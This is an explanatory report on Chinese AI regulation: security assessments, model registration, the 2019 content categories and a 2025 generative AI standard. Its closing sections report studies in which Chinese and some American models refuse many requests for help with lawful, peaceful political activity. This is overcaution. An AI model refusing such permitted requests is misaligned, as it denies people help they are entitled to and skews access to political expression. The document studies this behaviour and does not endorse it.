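The assessment duty first applied to AI through rules on online audio and video that three agencies issued in November 2019. In a Q&A from 中央网信办, a CAC official gave deepfakes as one reason for the rules. In the Chinese text from 中央网信办, Article 10 requires an assessment when a provider launches audio or video services that use deep learning or virtual reality and have "media attributes or social mobilisation functions" (媒体属性或者社会动员功能). This differs slightly from the wording of 2018. Article 10 leaves the procedure to "relevant state provisions" without naming any, although the 2018 Assessment Provisions are the obvious candidate.

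The recommendation algorithm rules of 2022 returned to the 2018 wording and placed two duties on providers with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity. Article 27 requires them to carry out a security assessment. Article 24 requires them to file their algorithms within 10 working days after starting a service, with details such as the type of algorithm, where they use it and a self-assessment report. The 2018 provisions, by contrast, require a new service's security assessment report before launch.

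The 2023 deep synthesis rules apply both duties to synthetic media. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published typical network security cases* (2025) records that one of the CAC's sample cases from September 2025 was about the rules' assessment requirement, so officials enforce it.

The April 2023 draft of the generative AI measures would have required security assessments for a wider range of services. In DigiChina's translation, Article 6 required providers to submit a security assessment to the CAC under the 2018 Assessment Provisions before offering generative AI to the public. It made no exception for services without public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity, so even a plant-identification chatbot would have needed an assessment.

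Article 17 of the final measures restores the condition that a service must be able to shape opinion or mobilise people, drops the word "before" and replaces the reference to the 2018 provisions with "relevant state provisions". The Library of Congress summarises the article as a duty to apply to the CAC for an assessment, but the Chinese text only requires providers to carry one out (开展安全评估). On paper, the article is considerably looser than the draft. The restored condition also implies that some public AI services can do neither of these things, since otherwise it would have no purpose. But the CAC soon changed the procedure, which the vaguer reference allowed it to do without amending the measures.

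### A registration that works like a licence

For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process in 2024. The lawyers described two parallel registrations. The original algorithm filing is largely a formality. Public-facing generative AI products then go through a much more demanding registration of the model. No published regulation set out this second registration at the time.

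To register a model, a company submits documents including a security self-assessment, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It gives the provincial CAC office test accounts so that officials can try the model before launch. If officials dislike the model's answers, the company adjusts it and the testing starts again. Bit Wise's sources agreed that content was the main concern but disagreed about other details, including whether provincial offices run the tests or just forward the documents to Beijing.

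Angela Huyue Zhang and Matt Sheehan, two scholars of Chinese AI policy, disagree about whether the security assessment requirement amounts to a licence. According to lawyers Zhang cites, many companies now only have to register their assessments with local CAC offices. Sheehan argues that regulators have turned registration into something closer to licensing by refusing to accept a registration until they are satisfied with the model's safety.

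For public chatbots, Bit Wise's evidence supports Sheehan, because a company that cannot launch until officials accept its registration needs their permission. The CAC has a legal reason to avoid calling this a licence: China's Administrative Licensing Law does not allow a departmental rule to create one. Zhang's description better fits companies that build applications on someone else's registered model, since those companies now go through a simpler local registration.

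By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the full filing and 955 applications had completed the local registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). That was up from 748 and 435 at the end of 2025, as reported in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Many companies can clearly get through the process, but the CAC does not publish unsuccessful or abandoned attempts, so we cannot tell from the totals how many models it has kept off the market or how long companies wait.

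### User thresholds in the 2026 rules

The human-like interaction measures of July 2026 have their own triggers for a security assessment, which Latham & Watkins lists. These triggers closely follow those in the 2018 provisions, except that they set numerical thresholds for growth.

| Reason for an assessment | 2018 Assessment Provisions | 2026 human-like interaction measures |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | New service or function with opinion attributes or mobilisation capacity | New human-like interaction service or feature |
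| New technology | Major change in those qualities | Significant change to the service |
| Growth | Marked increase in users that causes a major change in those qualities | 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users |
| Risk | Illegal or harmful information has spread despite existing controls | Security risks that may affect national security or the public interest |
| Official demand | Written notice from the CAC's local office or the police | Other circumstances the CAC requires |

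If the video app offered an AI companion, its provider would have to assess the companion again once the service had a million registered users, even if few of them returned. The provider could no longer argue about whether growth had changed the nature of the service. The threshold for monthly users is low for a country of China's size, so a moderately successful companion app would soon reach it.

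Much of the new assessment covers the harm a service might cause to one person talking to it alone, whereas the 2018 provisions focused on what a crowd might do. Providers must still report on their security measures, but they must also cover training data, how long people use the service, the protection of children and elderly users, and the handling of users in extreme distress.

The 2026 measures are also easier to enforce. App stores must check that a companion app has completed its assessment before they list it. If a provider refuses to correct a breach and no other law sets a penalty, officials can fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan if the breach endangers life and health and causes harm. Those fines are small for a large company, but it could lose most of its new users if app stores stopped listing its app.

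## Encouraged, undesirable and illegal content

In a security assessment, a provider explains how it controls illegal and harmful information. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents* (2019), or 2019 Ecology Provisions, define that information most fully. They took effect on 1 March 2020 and also describe the content that the authorities would like people to post.

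### What "ecological governance" means

Article 2 defines ecological governance as the work that government, companies, society and internet users do to promote "positive energy" and deal with illegal and undesirable information. Positive energy (正能量) is the official term for content that serves the Party's social and policy goals. The word "ecological" compares the internet to a shared environment that everyone must help keep clean.

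Earlier propaganda policy required the news media to emphasise the positive but generally did not specify what that meant, according to the China Media Project. The 2019 Ecology Provisions do specify it, and they apply to everyone who publishes online.

The rules regulate content producers, the platforms that transmit content, and the people and organisations that use those platforms. These roles overlap, since somebody who posts a video is both a user and a producer. Under Article 19, people who set up or run chat groups must also manage what members post there.

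### The three classes

Article 5 encourages seven kinds of content:

1. explanations of Xi Jinping's political thought
2. the Party's policies and major decisions
3. highlights of economic and social development
4. core socialist values and the national spirit
5. answers to public concerns that help to build consensus
6. material that raises the international influence of Chinese culture
7. other tasteful and responsible content that promotes unity and stability

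Article 6 prohibits eleven kinds of illegal information:

1. opposition to the constitution's basic principles
2. threats to national security, leaks of state secrets, subversion and damage to national unity
3. harm to the state's honour and interests
4. distortion, vilification or denial of the deeds and spirit of heroes and martyrs, and attacks on their names, portraits or honour
5. promotion of terrorism or extremism
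6. incitement of ethnic hatred or discrimination
7. attacks on religious policy, and promotion of cults or superstition
8. rumours that disturb economic and social order
9. obscenity, gambling, violence and incitement to crime
10. insults, slander and breaches of privacy or other rights
11. anything else that laws or State Council regulations prohibit

Most of this comes from the State Council's 2000 list, but the items on heroes and on terrorism are additions. In a 2021 commentary published by Nihon University in Tokyo, Wu Jinchao links the item on heroes to an April 2018 law protecting heroes and martyrs, which responded to satire of their stories on social media.

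Article 7 lists nine kinds of undesirable information:

1. exaggerated headlines that seriously misrepresent the content
2. hype about gossip and scandal
3. improper comments on disasters
4. sexual innuendo
5. gore and horror
6. incitement of discrimination against groups or regions
7. vulgarity
8. content that may lead minors to copy dangerous or antisocial acts or pick up bad habits
9. anything else that harms the online ecology

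Each class carries a different duty.

| Class | Producers | Platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraged | Encouraged to publish it | Encouraged to display it prominently |
| Undesirable | Must take measures to "prevent and resist" it | Must "prevent and resist" its spread and keep it out of prominent positions |
| Illegal | Must not make, copy or publish it | Must not spread it |

### A flood, a headline and a hero

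Suppose a river floods a town, and a resident correctly posts that the official warning came two hours after the water did. The post is accurate, so it is not a rumour in the ordinary sense and should not be illegal under Article 6. It could still be an "improper" comment on a disaster under Article 7, which does not define "improper" and makes no exception for true statements. The resident might argue that giving the times of the flood and the warning is reporting, not commenting. That argument would be weaker if the post also demanded the mayor's resignation.

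Even Article 6 may be a risk in practice. Steven Butler of the Committee to Protect Journalists says in *China's Provinces at Forefront of Online Censorship Enforcement* (Azeem, 2020) that a rumour in China is basically anything officials dislike, whether or not it is true.

The rule on headlines is clearer. Article 7 treats an exaggerated headline as undesirable if it is seriously inconsistent with the article. For example, "Shopkeeper caught with stolen goods" is undesirable above an article in which the police find that the shopkeeper bought the goods honestly. If the headline names the shopkeeper, it may also be slander, which is illegal. "You won't believe what this shopkeeper sells" above an article about teapots probably doesn't break this rule, because the mismatch isn't serious.

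A cartoon in which a celebrated soldier who died in battle grumbles about the army's food would probably be illegal, because Article 6 prohibits distorting or vilifying a hero's deeds and spirit, with no exception for humour or fiction. A parody of a clumsy television series about the same soldier is harder to classify. Its author could say that the target is the series, but accepting that defence would be risky for a platform.

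### What platforms must do

Under Article 9, a platform must write its own detailed content rules, put someone in charge of content governance and employ enough qualified staff. It must also have systems for reviewing posts and comments, patrolling its pages and responding to emergencies.

Article 10 requires platforms to act on undesirable as well as illegal information, keep records of it and report it. In practice, the two classes are therefore treated more alike than the words "prevent and resist" suggest. However, the Cyberspace Administration's Chinese text calls for "handling measures" (处置措施), which need not mean deletion. For an article with a misleading headline, a platform could presumably stop recommending it or make the author rewrite the headline.

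Article 11 bars platforms from showing undesirable information in thirteen kinds of prominent position. These include front pages, pop-up windows, trending searches, the recommendation areas of online shops and the words that keyboard software suggests.

Article 12 requires a platform's personalised recommendation model to meet the requirements of Articles 10 and 11, and the platform must provide for human intervention and user choice. It is unclear whether this obliges an algorithm to promote encouraged content. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, interprets the provisions as requiring it, but the text better supports treating promotion as optional. Article 11 only encourages platforms to display such content, and the penalty clause for that article covers only the ban on undesirable information. Even so, a platform that wanted good relations with the CAC would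 be unlikely to rely on this reading.

Platforms must also write an annual report on their content governance, including the performance of the person in charge. Article 17 does not specify who receives the report or whether the public may see it. Because the CAC has a duty to evaluate platforms, Wu infers that the report is meant for regulators.

Article 23 forbids producers, platforms and users from using deep learning or virtual reality for activities that laws or State Council regulations already prohibit. It therefore bans a slanderous fake video but not a harmless face swap. The companion rules on audio and video, issued a month earlier, went further on deepfakes by requiring conspicuous labels.

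### Toutiao and the missing editor

The duty to provide for human intervention followed a long dispute over Toutiao, a news app that ByteDance launched in 2012. It chose stories for each reader by algorithm, and by 2016 it was China's most popular. In December 2016, as Sheehan recounts, ByteDance's founder Zhang Yiming told the magazine *Caijing* that the app simply matched people with what interested them, vulgar or not. He rejected the idea that it needed an editor-in-chief. Within days the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, replied in an editorial that editors-in-chief were needed even more in an age of algorithms.

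The criticism grew over the next year. On three consecutive days in September 2017, the newspaper's website attacked recommendation algorithms for spreading vulgar content, trapping readers in "information cocoons" and harming creators. In December the CAC's Beijing office summoned Toutiao's managers for spreading vulgar content and operating a news platform without a permit. Two days later Toutiao replaced its "Society" channel with one that promoted news in line with the Party's message and was called "New Era", a slogan of Xi's.

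In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. The broadcasting regulator permanently banned another ByteDance app, which people used to share jokes. Zhang apologised publicly and promised to align the company's algorithms with national values.

Some of the complaints were justified. News apps carried misleading medical advertisements, and an employee of one of Toutiao's competitors told Sheehan that their team added sexual content to people's feeds whenever user numbers fell. But Sheehan argues that the Party's main concern was who decides what people read. It could always hold a person responsible for featuring a story in a newspaper or on an ordinary website. Toutiao let an algorithm make that decision, and Article 12 brings a person back into it. The September 2019 draft had already encouraged platforms to use human editors as well as algorithms,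 according to MLex's *New Chinese rules on Internet content published for consultation* (2019).

### Penalties and the missing fines

When a producer publishes illegal information, Article 34 requires the platform to impose the first sanctions. The platform must remove the content, report it and take measures such as warning the producer, restricting the account or closing it. No equivalent clause covers producers who publish content that is merely undesirable.

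For platforms, the consequences depend on the breach:

- **Spreading illegal information, or failing to deal with illegal or undesirable information:** officials apply the Cybersecurity Law, the State Council's 2000 regulation and other laws (Article 35).
- **Showing undesirable information in a prominent position:** officials summon the platform for a talk, issue a warning and order it to correct the problem. If it refuses or the case is serious, they suspend updates and apply other laws (Article 36).
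- **Lacking the required systems, recommendation controls or annual report:** the same steps apply (Article 37).

Article 38 refers most other breaches, including the misuse of deep learning, to existing laws. Article 39 provides for restricting serious offenders' online activity and banning them from the industry, also under other laws and state rules. The provisions create no crimes of their own, although Azeem describes them as criminalising rumours.

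The September 2019 draft included fines of 100,000 to 500,000 yuan for serious content violations. The China Media Project noted that the final version appeared to have dropped them, and Articles 34 to 40 contain no amounts. The CAC may have removed the fines because they were too high for a departmental rule.

The change made little difference for illegal content, because Article 35 leads to the Cybersecurity Law, which already provided for fines in the same range. It made more difference for undesirable content, because the law's fines cover information prohibited by laws or State Council regulations, and a vulgar joke or a silly headline usually breaks neither. However, in July 2026 the CAC proposed expanding the basic rules for internet information services from 27 articles to 94, according to MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026).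 Those rules are a State Council regulation, so they could set fines for undesirable content.

### Is "undesirable" too vague to follow?

Xinhua's *Internet watchdog solicits public opinion on draft internet management regulation* (2019) lists the official aims as good order, the protection of people's lawful rights and a clean cyberspace. A CAC official also said that the provisions clarified what counted as positive, illegal and harmful content. This case has some merit, since few people would defend a misleading headline or a video that encourages children to try a dangerous stunt. A category between encouraged and illegal content lets platforms restrict such material without treating it as a crime. A Beijing homemaker told Azeem that she supported the new rules because online commenters "behave like a herd".

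Jeremy Daum of the translation site China Law Translate called the provisions "distressingly vague and easily abused". Wu makes a similar point about the last item in Article 7, arguing that people will disagree about what harms the online ecology and that the provisions give no standard for deciding.

The vagueness of "undesirable" content matters more because platforms must act on such content and report it, as well as keep it off the front page. A reviewer who is unsure about a post on a flood therefore has a reason to remove it altogether. The objection to vague wording is strongest for "improper" comments on disasters, because criticism of officials is most useful when something has gone wrong.

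There is little evidence of what the provisions changed. Critics often cite Li Wenliang, the Wuhan doctor whom police questioned for warning former classmates about a new illness, later identified as COVID-19. His case is good evidence that officials can abuse a ban on rumours, but it does not show the impact of these provisions, which took effect after the police questioned him.

### From encouragement to duty in the algorithm rules

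In 2019 the CAC encouraged platforms to follow "mainstream values" (主流价值导向) and display positive content. The 2022 recommendation algorithm rules made part of this mandatory by requiring providers to actively spread positive energy and intervene manually in trending topics so that what they promote fits mainstream values. The rules also clarified the vague 2019 reference to "user choice" by giving people the right to switch off personalised recommendations.

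Sheehan finds that concern about online content prompted the algorithm rules and that other concerns later widened them. In September 2020, the magazine *Renwu* described how delivery apps' algorithms pushed couriers to run red lights to meet their deadlines. The article caused a public outcry. Advisers who helped draft the rules told Sheehan that the article was the reason the CAC's August 2021 draft included protections for workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. The rules also restrict unfair price discrimination between customers.

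A ban on using algorithms for unfair competition appeared only in the final version, after the market regulator joined as a co-author. Sheehan infers that the regulator asked for the ban. This is likely, but less certain than the account of the labour clause.

### The categories in generative AI rules

Article 4 of the 2023 generative AI measures requires services to uphold core socialist values, which the 2019 Ecology Provisions had only encouraged producers to promote. It also prohibits content that incites subversion, endangers national security, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability, among other things.

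*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, has a more detailed list in its appendix. The list contains 31 risks, which only partly match the 2019 categories. The standard has been in force since 1 November 2025. It is a recommended standard, not a regulation, but its stated purposes include supporting the registration of AI services.

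| 2019 category | Closest risk in the 2025 standard |
|---|---|
| **Illegal (Article 6)** | |
| 1. Constitutional principles | Overthrow of the socialist system (partial match) |
| 2. National security and unity | Subversion, separatism and threats to national security |
| 3. State honour and interests | Harm to national interests and image |
| 4. Heroes and martyrs | No separate item; general protection of honour and reputation |
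| 5. Terrorism and extremism | Same |
| 6. Ethnic hatred | Ethnic hatred and ethnic discrimination |
| 7. Religious policy, cults, superstition | No separate item |
| 8. Rumours | False and harmful information |
| 9. Obscenity, gambling, violence | Violence, obscenity and pornography; gambling not named |
| 10. Insults, slander, privacy | Reputation, honour and privacy |
| 11. Other prohibited content | Same |
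| **Undesirable (Article 7)** | |
| 1. Misleading headlines | None |
| 2. Gossip and scandal | None |
| 3. Improper comments on disasters | None |
| 4. Sexual innuendo | None, unless obscene |
| 5. Gore and horror | Violence (partial match) |
| 6. Group and regional discrimination | Nine kinds of discrimination, including by region, gender and age |
| 7. Vulgarity | None |
| 8. Bad influence on minors | Harm to physical or mental health (partial match) |
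| 9. Other harm to the online ecology | None |

Most of the illegal content in the 2019 lists is also covered by the standard. Discrimination is the only undesirable category with a full counterpart, and it has gained importance, since providers need at least 50 test questions for each kind of discrimination, the same minimum as for subversion. The standard also adds risks missing from the 2019 lists, such as breaches of intellectual property, leaks of trade secrets and seriously inaccurate answers in fields like medicine.

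A chatbot's criticism of the late flood warning would not clearly match any of the 31 risks. But Article 7 would still require the chatbot's provider, as a producer of online content, to resist "improper" comments.

The standard also weakens the distinction between the two classes. It uses a single term, "illegal and unhealthy information" (违法不良信息), for content that contains any of 29 of the 31 risks. A company may not train a model on a source if more than 5% of the sampled content falls under that term. In tests of the finished model, at least 90% of answers must contain none of the 31 risks.

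Unlike the 2019 Ecology Provisions, the standard also limits unnecessary refusals. A model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and may refuse no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions it should answer must include some about China's political system, history and heroes, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot avoid these subjects.

### What Chinese models refuse

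*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. It used 216 English prompts that set the same requests in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Some asked for help organising people and others only for help expressing an opinion, and both kinds had versions for and against the government.

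Four models from Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Kimi, refused 86.1% of requests set in China, but only 24.0% of the same requests set abroad and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. They refused 53.7% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government and 23.6% of requests only to express support. When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap between China and elsewhere was much smaller, partly because the models more often deflected a request than openly refused it.

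The experiment shows that the setting changes how these models respond, but not why. Developers choose training data, safety methods and filters together, and Liu and colleagues could not separate the effect of regulation from other influences. The 2019 categories also do not fit the results especially well, since neither Article 6 nor Article 7 mentions organising a lawful petition, let alone one that supports the government. The results seem closer to the 2018 Assessment Provisions' concern with social mobilisation.

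Models from American developers showed a weaker version of the same pattern, refusing 22.9% of the requests set in China and none of those set abroad. AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) similarly reports that Anthropic's Claude would write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump but not one criticising China's leader. Chinese content rules probably did not cause those refusals directly, but they could have caused them indirectly through censored training data.

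Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. ChatGLM, in a version released before the generative AI measures took effect in August 2023, refused about 10% of the questions in Chinese, while three later Chinese models refused between 32% and 60%. Pan and Xu caution that ChatGLM's academic origins may explain the difference. All four models appeared after the 2019 Ecology Provisions had taken effect, so comparing them cannot show how a Chinese chatbot would have answered without those rules.
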